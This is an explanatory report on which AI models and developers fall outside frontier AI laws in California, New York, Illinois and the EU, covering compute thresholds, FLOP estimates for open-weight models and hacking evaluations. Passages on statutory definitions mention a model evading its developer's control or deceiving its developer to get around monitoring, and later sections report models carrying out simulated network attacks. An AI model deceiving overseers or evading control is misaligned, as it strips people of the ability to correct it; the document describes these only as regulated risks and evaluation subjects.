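# Which dangerous AI models and companies fall outside laws written for the largest developers

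## What the frontier AI laws require and whom they bind

Frontier AI laws put safety duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The four laws are California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), Illinois's SB 315, and the rules in the European Union's AI Act for models with "systemic risk". All four identify the models they cover mainly by how much computing was used to train them, and the three state laws then sort developers by revenue. A coverage gap exists when a model that could do the harm these laws aim to prevent falls outside them, which may happen because it took less computing to train, because somebody built it from another model, or because its developer is small or far away.

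### Models, compute and weights

California's SB 53 defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The enacted text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI legislation. New York and Illinois use the same words. The EU instead uses the term "general-purpose AI model", which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* defines by "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. Because that definition leaves a good deal to judgment, the European Commission's guidelines add a rough threshold of at least 10^23 training operations plus the ability to generate language, images or video, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).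 Meeting the threshold is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to qualify.

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside it that help determine how an input becomes an output. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step. FLOP here means the total number of operations, not the number per second. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, mistakenly gives one threshold in operations "per second". Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second without a pause, would need almost four months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

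Many developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and further train these open-weight models. The committee noted that outsiders can inspect open tools but can also easily alter them.

### Why the laws start from compute

A compute threshold lets a developer know whether a law applies before it spends money on training, because it plans the training run in advance and can calculate the total. Testing for danger directly would be ideal, but nobody can test a model before it exists. The state definitions therefore cover a developer who has only begun to train a model above the threshold. In SB 53's instructions for a yearly review of its definitions, the California Legislature said that a test should let people determine beforehand whether the law covers them, be simple to apply, and be verifiable by outsiders.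 Few measures of capability would meet all three criteria.

Compute also roughly tracks capability. The Assembly committee reasoned that AI progress comes mostly from "scaling", meaning more resources for training, so the frontier models at any time are generally those trained with the most compute. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, gives the same reason for the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which is meant to capture the most advanced models, developed by a handful of companies. Neither body treated this relationship as fixed. The committee expected training to become more efficient, so a model capable of catastrophe might need less compute in future, and it accepted that compute might stop being the best proxy.

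And compute is expensive. A high threshold spares university groups and most small firms without anyone having to write an exemption for them.

### The four regimes side by side

The state laws share most of their wording. New York's text comes from the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that replaced the first version of the RAISE Act. Illinois's text comes from the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), and the table uses the penalties in the version the Illinois Senate passed. For the EU, activeMind.legal reproduces the compute presumption in Article 51 of the AI Act, and a compliance summary titled *EU AI Act* lists the duties. Article 101 sets the fines.

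| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU systemic-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | Foundation model, more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | General-purpose model; more than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption |
| Company test | Heavier duties if revenue, with affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year | Same | Same | None |
| Duties on every covered developer | Basic transparency report; incident reports within 15 days; no false statements about catastrophic risk; whistleblower protection | Basic transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours; no false statements about catastrophic risk | As New York, plus whistleblower protection | Evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; ensure cybersecurity |
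| Further duties on large developers | Published safety framework; summaries of risk assessments; anonymous internal reporting channel | Framework; summaries; disclosure statement; share of the regulator's costs | As New York, plus anonymous channel and yearly independent audit | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
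| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General and an office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General; emergency management agency for disclosure statements | European Commission |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

The EU compute threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the EU has no revenue threshold. A small company's model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law, but the company has no duties under the three state laws. The July 2026 consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* still allows the Commission to designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Providers of general-purpose models that meet neither test must still prepare technical documentation,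 give information to companies that build on their models, comply with copyright law and provide a summary of the training content.

### Two tiers of developer

Each state law defines two classes of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that also exceeds the revenue threshold.

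A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report only has to give the developer's website, contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these items concerns the model's dangers. The developer must also report critical safety incidents and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the deadline drops to 24 hours in all three states, and the developer must report it to a suitable authority, such as the police.

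The heavier tier requires a large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must explain how the developer defines dangerous capability, what it does when a model reaches that level, how it secures unreleased weights, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The developer must review the framework every year, and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of internal use every three months, unless another schedule applies. No state prescribes how safe a model has to be, but a developer can be fined for breaking the rules it writes for itself.

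New York requires developers to provide the framework "in detail", a phrase missing from California's version. Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither of the other states requires this. Illinois also requires an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates to the employee. California's SB 53 has the same channel, in the part that amends the Labor Code, although the law firm presents Illinois's as an advance on California.

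Several summaries leave out the lower tier of frontier developers. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* says both states' laws "apply to large developers of frontier AI models", and the summary in AGORA's copy of SB 53 mentions only large frontier developers. But SB 53 itself requires every frontier developer to publish a basic transparency report and file incident reports. The mistake is understandable, because in all three states the civil penalties for breaking these duties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that never publishes its report breaks the law but faces no such penalty. In California, smaller developers can still be sued under the whistleblower chapter. An employee responsible for handling safety incidents can sue any frontier developer over retaliation, and a court can grant an injunction and award legal fees.

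New York's disclosure rule requires large frontier developers to file, but its daily fine of $1,000 applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current filing. The bill never defines "large frontier model". Illinois copied the wording, at least in the text its Senate passed.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The state duties revolve around one definition, which stands in AGORA's copy of SB 53 and recurs in the other two laws. A risk is catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material, and if what might happen is this: by building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model, its developer contributes materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that costs more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

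- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information the public can get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It also does not count a fall in share prices as property damage.

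Developers must report a "critical safety incident", a term that is narrower than it sounds. Theft of a frontier model's weights, or loss of control of the model, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

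The main chapter of California's law also builds the size limit into its definition of catastrophic risk. If a model trained with 10^25 operations gave someone working instructions for a nerve agent, this would not count as a catastrophic risk, however many people died, because the model is not a frontier model. The whistleblower chapter uses the broader term "foundation model" in its definition, so the law protects an employee of a frontier developer who reports a danger from one of the company's smaller models. The state encourages developers to report incidents involving these smaller models but does not require it.

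The EU defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, according to the text quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu. This standard rises as the most advanced models improve, but the training compute above which a model is presumed to meet it stays at 10^25 floating-point operations until the Commission amends it.

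### How coverage narrowed

The 10^26 threshold entered American policy with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more compute than that. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, on the view that a specialised model might be dangerous at a thousandth of the compute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. None of the three state laws has a comparable lower threshold.

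California's first attempt was SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill of 2024. According to the Assembly committee, it would have covered models that took 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required far more of their developers than SB 53 does. Before training a model, developers would have needed safety protocols and a way to shut the model down. They would also have had to undergo outside audits, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new Board of Frontier Models could have issued regulations changing which models the law covered. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers meant to train a covered model. If a model caused death, injury or damage, the developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it for a first offence,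 and up to 30% for a repeat offence.

The Legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He wrote that by focusing only on the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so imposed stringent standards on even the basic functions of a large model. His objections could be read as a call for a law that applies wherever there is risk. The law that followed a year later again covered only the largest models, with much lighter duties.

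SB 53 narrowed as it moved through the California legislature. In early July 2025 it applied to anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then added a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By September the threshold was $500 million. The September analysis lists other changes made in response to opponents. The bill no longer included the independent audits planned for 2030, coverage of foundation models below the compute threshold, or the Attorney General's power to change the definition of a covered developer, and the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. The definition of catastrophe also lost the words "scheme, or course of conduct", so a series of smaller attacks no longer counts as one catastrophe.

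But the drafters lowered the death toll that defines a catastrophe from more than 100 to more than 50. When they raised the revenue threshold, they also added a lower tier so that developers with revenue under $500 million would at least owe a basic report. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he presented it as a blueprint for other states.

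New York followed the blueprint late and under pressure. Its legislature had passed a different RAISE Act in June 2025. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the original company test as more than $100 million in total spending on compute for training frontier models. That version also had a clause, since deleted, on models derived from others. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after lawmakers had agreed to rewrite it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replaced the spending test with the $500 million revenue test, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes as narrowing the class of large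 developers. A laboratory with rich investors and few customers could be covered under the old test but not under the new one.

The amendment to New York's RAISE Act slightly widened the range of models the law covers. The original threshold required $100 million in compute costs as well as 10^26 operations, while the final one follows California in counting operations alone, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). MultiState also notes that the final law keeps the 72-hour deadline for incident reports but not the audits or whistleblower protections. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The Illinois law uses California's definitions unchanged, so it binds the same developers, but it restores the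 audits that both other states had dropped.

### The case for narrow coverage

California's legislators deliberately left out smaller developers and gave their reason in SB 53. One finding describes a need to track the frontier and warn the public about "the very most advanced" systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Much of that burden does not depend on a company's size. A framework, regular risk assessments, outside evaluators and an anonymous reporting channel require about as many staff at a developer earning $20 million as at one earning $20 billion, which would hardly notice the extra work.

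Evidence about risk may also support limiting these laws to the most heavily trained models. The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto advised policymakers to consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with tools such as a search engine. If this added danger appears first in the most heavily trained models, a law limited to them covers the part of the problem for which there is evidence. It also makes their developers publish information that lawmakers can use when writing later laws. The group warned that no single threshold would be adequate for every purpose, and wanted lawmakers to be able to change the metrics used in thresholds as well as their values.

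The definition is also clear, because a company can look up its revenue and estimate its compute without a regulator's help. Three states use the same definition, so the company only has to do this once. There were also political reasons for the definition, since the September analysis still listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents after all the cuts, with Anthropic among the supporters.

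These are good reasons for narrow coverage, but they depend on dangerous capability staying with the largest models and richest developers long enough for a legislature to notice that it is spreading. The California Legislature acknowledged in another finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

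### The order of the tests

The first test under these laws is whether the model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or 10^25 in the EU. The state totals include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. If the model does not meet this test, the state laws do not apply, but it may still be covered in the EU if the Commission has designated it or could do so.

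Under the state laws, but not the EU's, a developer's duties also depend on its revenue. Suppose a firm trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earned $300 million last year. In California, it would have to produce the basic transparency report and incident reports, but not a framework.

The laws also differ in territorial reach. New York's law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, and exempts accredited New York colleges and universities for academic research. SB 53 has no such clause. The EU rules apply to models placed on the EU market, wherever their developers are based.

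The last test is who trained the model, because the state laws bind only that developer. A hospital that only runs an agent on the model, or a start-up that only sells a product built on it, is not a frontier developer, even if that agent or product causes harm.

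## Measuring a model's training compute against the thresholds

Simple arithmetic is usually enough to tell whether an open-weight language model's training compute is near 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The estimate requires the number of parameters the model uses for each token and the number of tokens it was trained on, and many developers of such models publish both. Parameters are roughly the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of one. The leading American laboratories mostly don't publish these figures, so training compute is easiest to estimate for the companies that legislators had least in mind.

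### The basic count

The standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is roughly the number of operations training performs per parameter for each token. To process a token, the model multiplies its input by each parameter and adds up the results, which takes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the same parameters to calculate how each should change, which takes about four more. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) applies the formula to several unnamed models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, a little below the Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model.

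The Commission gives this formula for "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many of the largest open-weight models are instead mixtures of experts, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many parallel blocks, called experts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for each token, because its router picks two of eight experts. The operator still needs enough memory for all 47 billion, but the computation is that of a 13-billion-parameter model. The formula should therefore count only the active parameters. The Commission's annex has no separate formula for mixtures of experts, but its general rule gives the same result, because it multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass.

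GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, shows how much this matters. According to the developers' report, *GLM-5* (2026), the model has 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, and its base training used 28.5 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (28.5 × 10^12) ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about two thirds of the EU threshold and one fifteenth of the American one. Using GLM-5's total parameters by mistake would give 1.3 × 10^26 and wrongly put the model over both.

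The same formula can be rearranged to give the number of tokens at which a model of known size crosses a threshold. A model with 49 billion active parameters reaches the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP at about 34 trillion tokens and the American threshold of 10^26 at about 340 trillion. The largest training set among the Commission's examples is 36 trillion tokens. A developer could therefore cross the EU threshold with a model of this size and a training set of ordinary size, but would need roughly ten times as much data to cross the American one.

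### What belongs in the total

The formula covers the main training run, but for the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission's general rule is that a developer should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data (training text written by another model). If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

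Generating synthetic data can add substantially to a model's training compute. Generating text requires only the forward pass, which takes about two operations per active parameter per token. Suppose a developer uses a model with 100 billion active parameters to write 10 trillion tokens and keeps one trillion. Generating them all takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU threshold, not counting the compute used to train the new model.

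Several kinds of compute stay out of the total:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave
- exploratory research, even if it leads to more efficient training
- training the "parent" models from which the new model learns by distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models used to score answers
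- repeating calculations to save memory

The 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models uses a narrower total, which includes only compute that directly updates the model's parameters. The American totals include later training by the developer. Compute that other companies add raises separate questions.

The Commission's guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that counts training compute differently will probably have to defend its method to the Commission.

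### Counting from the hardware

A developer can also calculate training compute from its chip use. The European Commission's formula is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in operations per second and U the average share of that peak achieved. In one example in the annex, a language model took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

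At 50% utilisation, the ten thousand chips in the earlier example would need more than seven months to reach 10^26 FLOP, instead of almost four at full utilisation. Numerical precision also makes a large difference, because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally, so H has to be the chip's peak speed at the precision the developer used.

This method helps an outsider when a developer has disclosed its chips but not its tokens. NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a description of a model from the French company Mistral, mentions training on 3,000 H200 chips. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100. At 50% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 3,000 of them would take 78 days to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and over two years to reach the American threshold of 10^26. At 8-bit precision, where the peak roughly doubles,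 they would take about half as long. Without knowing how long the run lasted, an outsider can't tell whether Mistral Large 3 is over the EU threshold, but it is almost certainly under the American one.

Developers may use either method, or another, if in their best judgment the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their assumptions. They are allowed this margin partly because they often have to make the estimate before training ends. The margin does not change the EU threshold of 10^25, but a model estimated at more than about 7.7 × 10^24 could actually exceed it. GLM-5's base training, at 6.8 × 10^24, would stay under the threshold even if the true figure were 30% higher.

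### Placing recent open-weight models

The table applies the formula to six models. The figures for the two DeepSeek models come from the company's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and those for Moonshot AI's models come from *Kimi K2* (2025) and the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026). The size of Mistral Large 4 comes from Mistral's description of the model (2026).

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Tokens needed for 10^25 | Tokens needed for 10^26 |
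|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 128 trillion | 1,280 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 52 trillion | 520 trillion |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 42 trillion | 417 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 34 trillion | 340 trillion |
| Mistral Large 4 | 52 billion | Not in the description | – | 32 trillion | 321 trillion |
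| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | Not in the abstract | – | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is hard to place because its pre-training, the long first stage on general text, comes to an estimated 97% of the EU threshold. Another 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much as training on one trillion more tokens, would take it over. The estimate also leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in the text. Attention accounts for little of the computation when texts are short, but its share grows with their length, and DeepSeek built V4 to handle a million tokens at once. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that at this length V4 Pro needs only 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor, although it has more active parameters. Attention must therefore have made up most of the predecessor's computation at that length. V4 Pro's attention needs far less computation, but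 it still adds to the total.

Post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason, write code and follow instructions, also uses compute. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, and then distilled the specialists into one model. On a plain reading of the Commission's list, the compute for the distillation counts, but the compute that trained the specialists does not, because they are parent models used in distillation. Even with the specialists' training excluded, a careful total for V4 Pro is probably above 10^25, although DeepSeek could defend a reported figure slightly below that as within the 30% margin.

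Kimi K3 is easier to place, even without a token count, and is very probably over the EU threshold of 10^25. It would be under that threshold only if Moonshot AI had trained it on fewer than 16 trillion tokens, about as many as it used for the much smaller K2. If K3 was trained on as many tokens as GLM-5 (28.5 trillion), it would be at 1.8 × 10^25. With as many as DeepSeek's V4 Pro (33 trillion), it would be at 2.1 × 10^25. To reach the American threshold, it would have needed nearly five times as many tokens as V4 Pro.

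Mistral Large 4 could be on either side of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Its estimated training compute is 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP if we assume GLM-5's token count and 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP if we assume DeepSeek's. Mistral can calculate the exact figure, and under Article 52 of the AI Act it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model meets the threshold.

All six used far less than 10^26 operations in their main training runs. For a release of this kind, a rough count is normally enough to tell whether it meets the American compute threshold, but whether it meets the EU threshold may depend on details of post-training that only the developer knows.

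### The public tallies

The most cited public count comes from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much compute went into notable models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that Epoch was tracking three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. CSIS concluded that the state laws would in practice cover only these three models and their two developers.

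The tally doesn't support that conclusion, because a model may be absent either because it used less compute than the threshold or because its developer published too little for Epoch to make an estimate. None of the three models is from Anthropic or Google, and it would be strange if neither company had trained one on that scale by May 2026. CSIS itself describes how Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model that April, after reports that it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and how this prompted the White House to consider government review of new models. The count leaves out Mythos, so it is a poor guide to which developers the laws bind. If Epoch's estimates are right, it shows only that at least three models have crossed the American threshold.

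Outsiders have to infer a lot when they look for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI searched for models whose benchmark scores matched or beat those of the weakest models known to have used that much compute, such as the original GPT-4. It then checked Chinese leaderboards for models that outscored others known to be just under the threshold. For several of the models it found, the developers had disclosed too little for a direct estimate. A search based on performance may miss a heavily trained model that performs badly, or one that its developer uses only internally.

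Outsiders also cannot assume that each new flagship used more compute than the last. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, may have used less than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. OpenAI has not published a figure for either, but a change in training methods could explain a drop. GPT-4.5 was a very large model that owed most of its improvement to more pre-training. By 2025 developers were getting larger gains in mathematics and coding by applying reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to models that reason at length before they answer. This still took much less compute than pre-training. A smaller base model with more reinforcement learning could therefore beat a larger one and be cheaper to run for hundreds of millions of users.

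A laboratory's total use of compute can rise while the compute counted for its newest model falls. Epoch AI compared spending at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai and found that final training runs account for a minority of research and development compute. Much of the rest goes to experiments, and the Commission lets developers leave exploratory research out of the count even when it produces a more efficient training method.

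Under the state laws, a company that trains one model above 10^26 FLOP and then a better one below that threshold remains a frontier developer because of the older model. However, it owes no transparency report for the newer one.

### Enforcing a number that nobody publishes

All three states require a transparency report, but it does not have to include training compute, so journalists, rivals and customers cannot use it to check whether a company has classified its model correctly. If the company has decided that the model is below the threshold, there will be no report.

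The Commission is better placed. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, fine their developers and demand information from them, including the compute count and the assumptions behind it. Checking the count is harder. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the EU rules, President Biden's revoked executive order and the voluntary British approach, and found that all three relied on developers' own figures. None had an independent technical way to confirm a reported total or find an undisclosed training run.

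Cloud companies already keep billing records of which chips a customer used and for how long, which is most of the information the hardware formula needs. Ansari rates this method as usable now, but it misses developers that own their chips, and a customer can split a training run between providers. Software that classifies workloads has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, although nobody has systematically tested it against a customer trying to disguise its training. Electricity use can show that a large cluster is busy, but not always that it is training AI, because climate simulation can use a similar amount.

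A tamper-resistant meter on the chip would be the most direct check. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they are accessible through the chip's software. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough. Regulators who need an answer before the 2030s will have to rely on records, staff testimony and the threat of fines.

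Outsiders can estimate how much computing capacity a company has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates the capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and running their models. If a company has enough chips to train a model with 10^26 FLOP in a few weeks, its claim never to have done so is worth questioning, though capacity alone does not show how much computing went into any one model.

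### How a fixed capability slips below a fixed threshold

Even an accurate count of training compute becomes less informative over time, because developers keep improving model design, training methods and data to get the same capability from less compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year.

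If the factor is r, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 ÷ r^t after t years. The table shows the results for both ends of the range and for an illustrative tenfold improvement a year.

| Years from now | 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

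At the slowest rate of improvement, the training compute needed for a capability that requires exactly the American threshold today falls to the EU threshold in about 25 months. At the fastest rate, this takes less than seven months. At either rate, the compute needed falls below the American threshold almost immediately, because any improvement is enough.

The right-hand column is hard to believe beyond the first year. If efficiency improved 60-fold a year, a hundred H100 chips could do in a week of 2028 what now takes 10^26 FLOP. Kimi K3's developers claim about 2.5 times better scaling efficiency than Kimi K2, whose report came out a year earlier. That is slightly below the slow end of Barnett's range, though it is the company's own measurement of one family of models and may not capture everything that later training adds. Even the slow end would be a problem for a legislature that takes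 two years to amend a statute.

Barnett concludes that a threshold meant to stop dangerous models must come down as efficiency improves. He was writing about governments that might want to ban training above a certain level, which is a far stronger measure than making developers publish a safety framework. A disclosure law can tolerate missing some models. But under either kind of law, a threshold that stays at 10^26 will cover models with a given capability only if their developers reach it early or train inefficiently. This is easy to miss because the leading companies usually use their efficiency gains to build stronger models, so they may stay above the threshold while others reach last year's level below it.

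How dangerous such models are is a separate matter, and so is the effect of giving them more computing time when they answer.

### The opposite error

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. In June 2025 Epoch AI projected that, if trends in investment and compute continued, about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. By its estimate, Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. The projection counted only publicly announced models that involve a new training run and whose compute Epoch could estimate, so the true number might be higher.

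The count of three in May 2026 is far below that forecast. Developers may have turned to reinforcement learning on smaller models, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-5, or they may have trained large models and disclosed less about them. The public evidence can't distinguish between these explanations, so it helps to quote the forecast and the count together.

If the growth comes, a law meant for a handful of companies will reach many that are far behind the frontier. According to Ansari, the compute used in frontier training doubles about every six months. At that pace, if the largest run in early 2025 had used 10^26 FLOP, the largest in early 2030 would use about a thousand times as much. A university consortium or a mid-sized company training at 10^26 would then be filing reports about a model with a thousandth of the leader's compute. The revenue test would spare many of these developers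 the heavier duties in the American states, but not in the EU.

Whether it would be a mistake for the law to cover all 200 models depends on the law's purpose. Suppose efficiency improves threefold each year. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2030 would then match one trained with about 240 times as much compute in 2025, and would probably be far stronger than any model that existed when California passed SB 53. Most of the 200 models do not belong under a law meant for monitoring the most advanced developers, but all of them may belong under one meant for monitoring every model that can help someone build a weapon, along with others trained on less compute. One threshold cannot serve both purposes for long, because the compute used at the frontier is rising while the compute needed for any particular danger is falling.

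The EU is already debating its threshold, mostly over whether it covers too many models. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist better known for warning about AI risk, was among the experts who supported revising it. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but the Act contains no formula for doing so. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, although Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the coming months.

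Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. This would match the threshold in the American states and ease the burden on many developers well behind the frontier. Kimi K3 would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose status is now uncertain, would fall below the threshold. The Commission could then apply the systemic-risk rules to either model only by designating it.

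## Judging whether a model below the thresholds is dangerous

Most models below the thresholds could not contribute to the kind of catastrophe these laws describe, so leaving them out adds little risk. To judge whether a particular model is an exception, an evaluator can start with the harm in the statute, find tests of the capability that would enable it, and compare the model's results with those of models the law covers. The evaluator can then consider which safeguards would still work once anyone can download the weights.

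The relevant harms are those in the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk, chiefly help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The levels of death and damage in that definition stay the same as the best models improve. A model months behind the leaders can still give expert-level help, so its abilities matter more than its rank in judging whether it is dangerous. The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, because evaluators can test hacking fairly safely on simulated networks.

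### Hacking tests of open-weight models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest suited someone like a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest would normally take a specialist with ten years' experience. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

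AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

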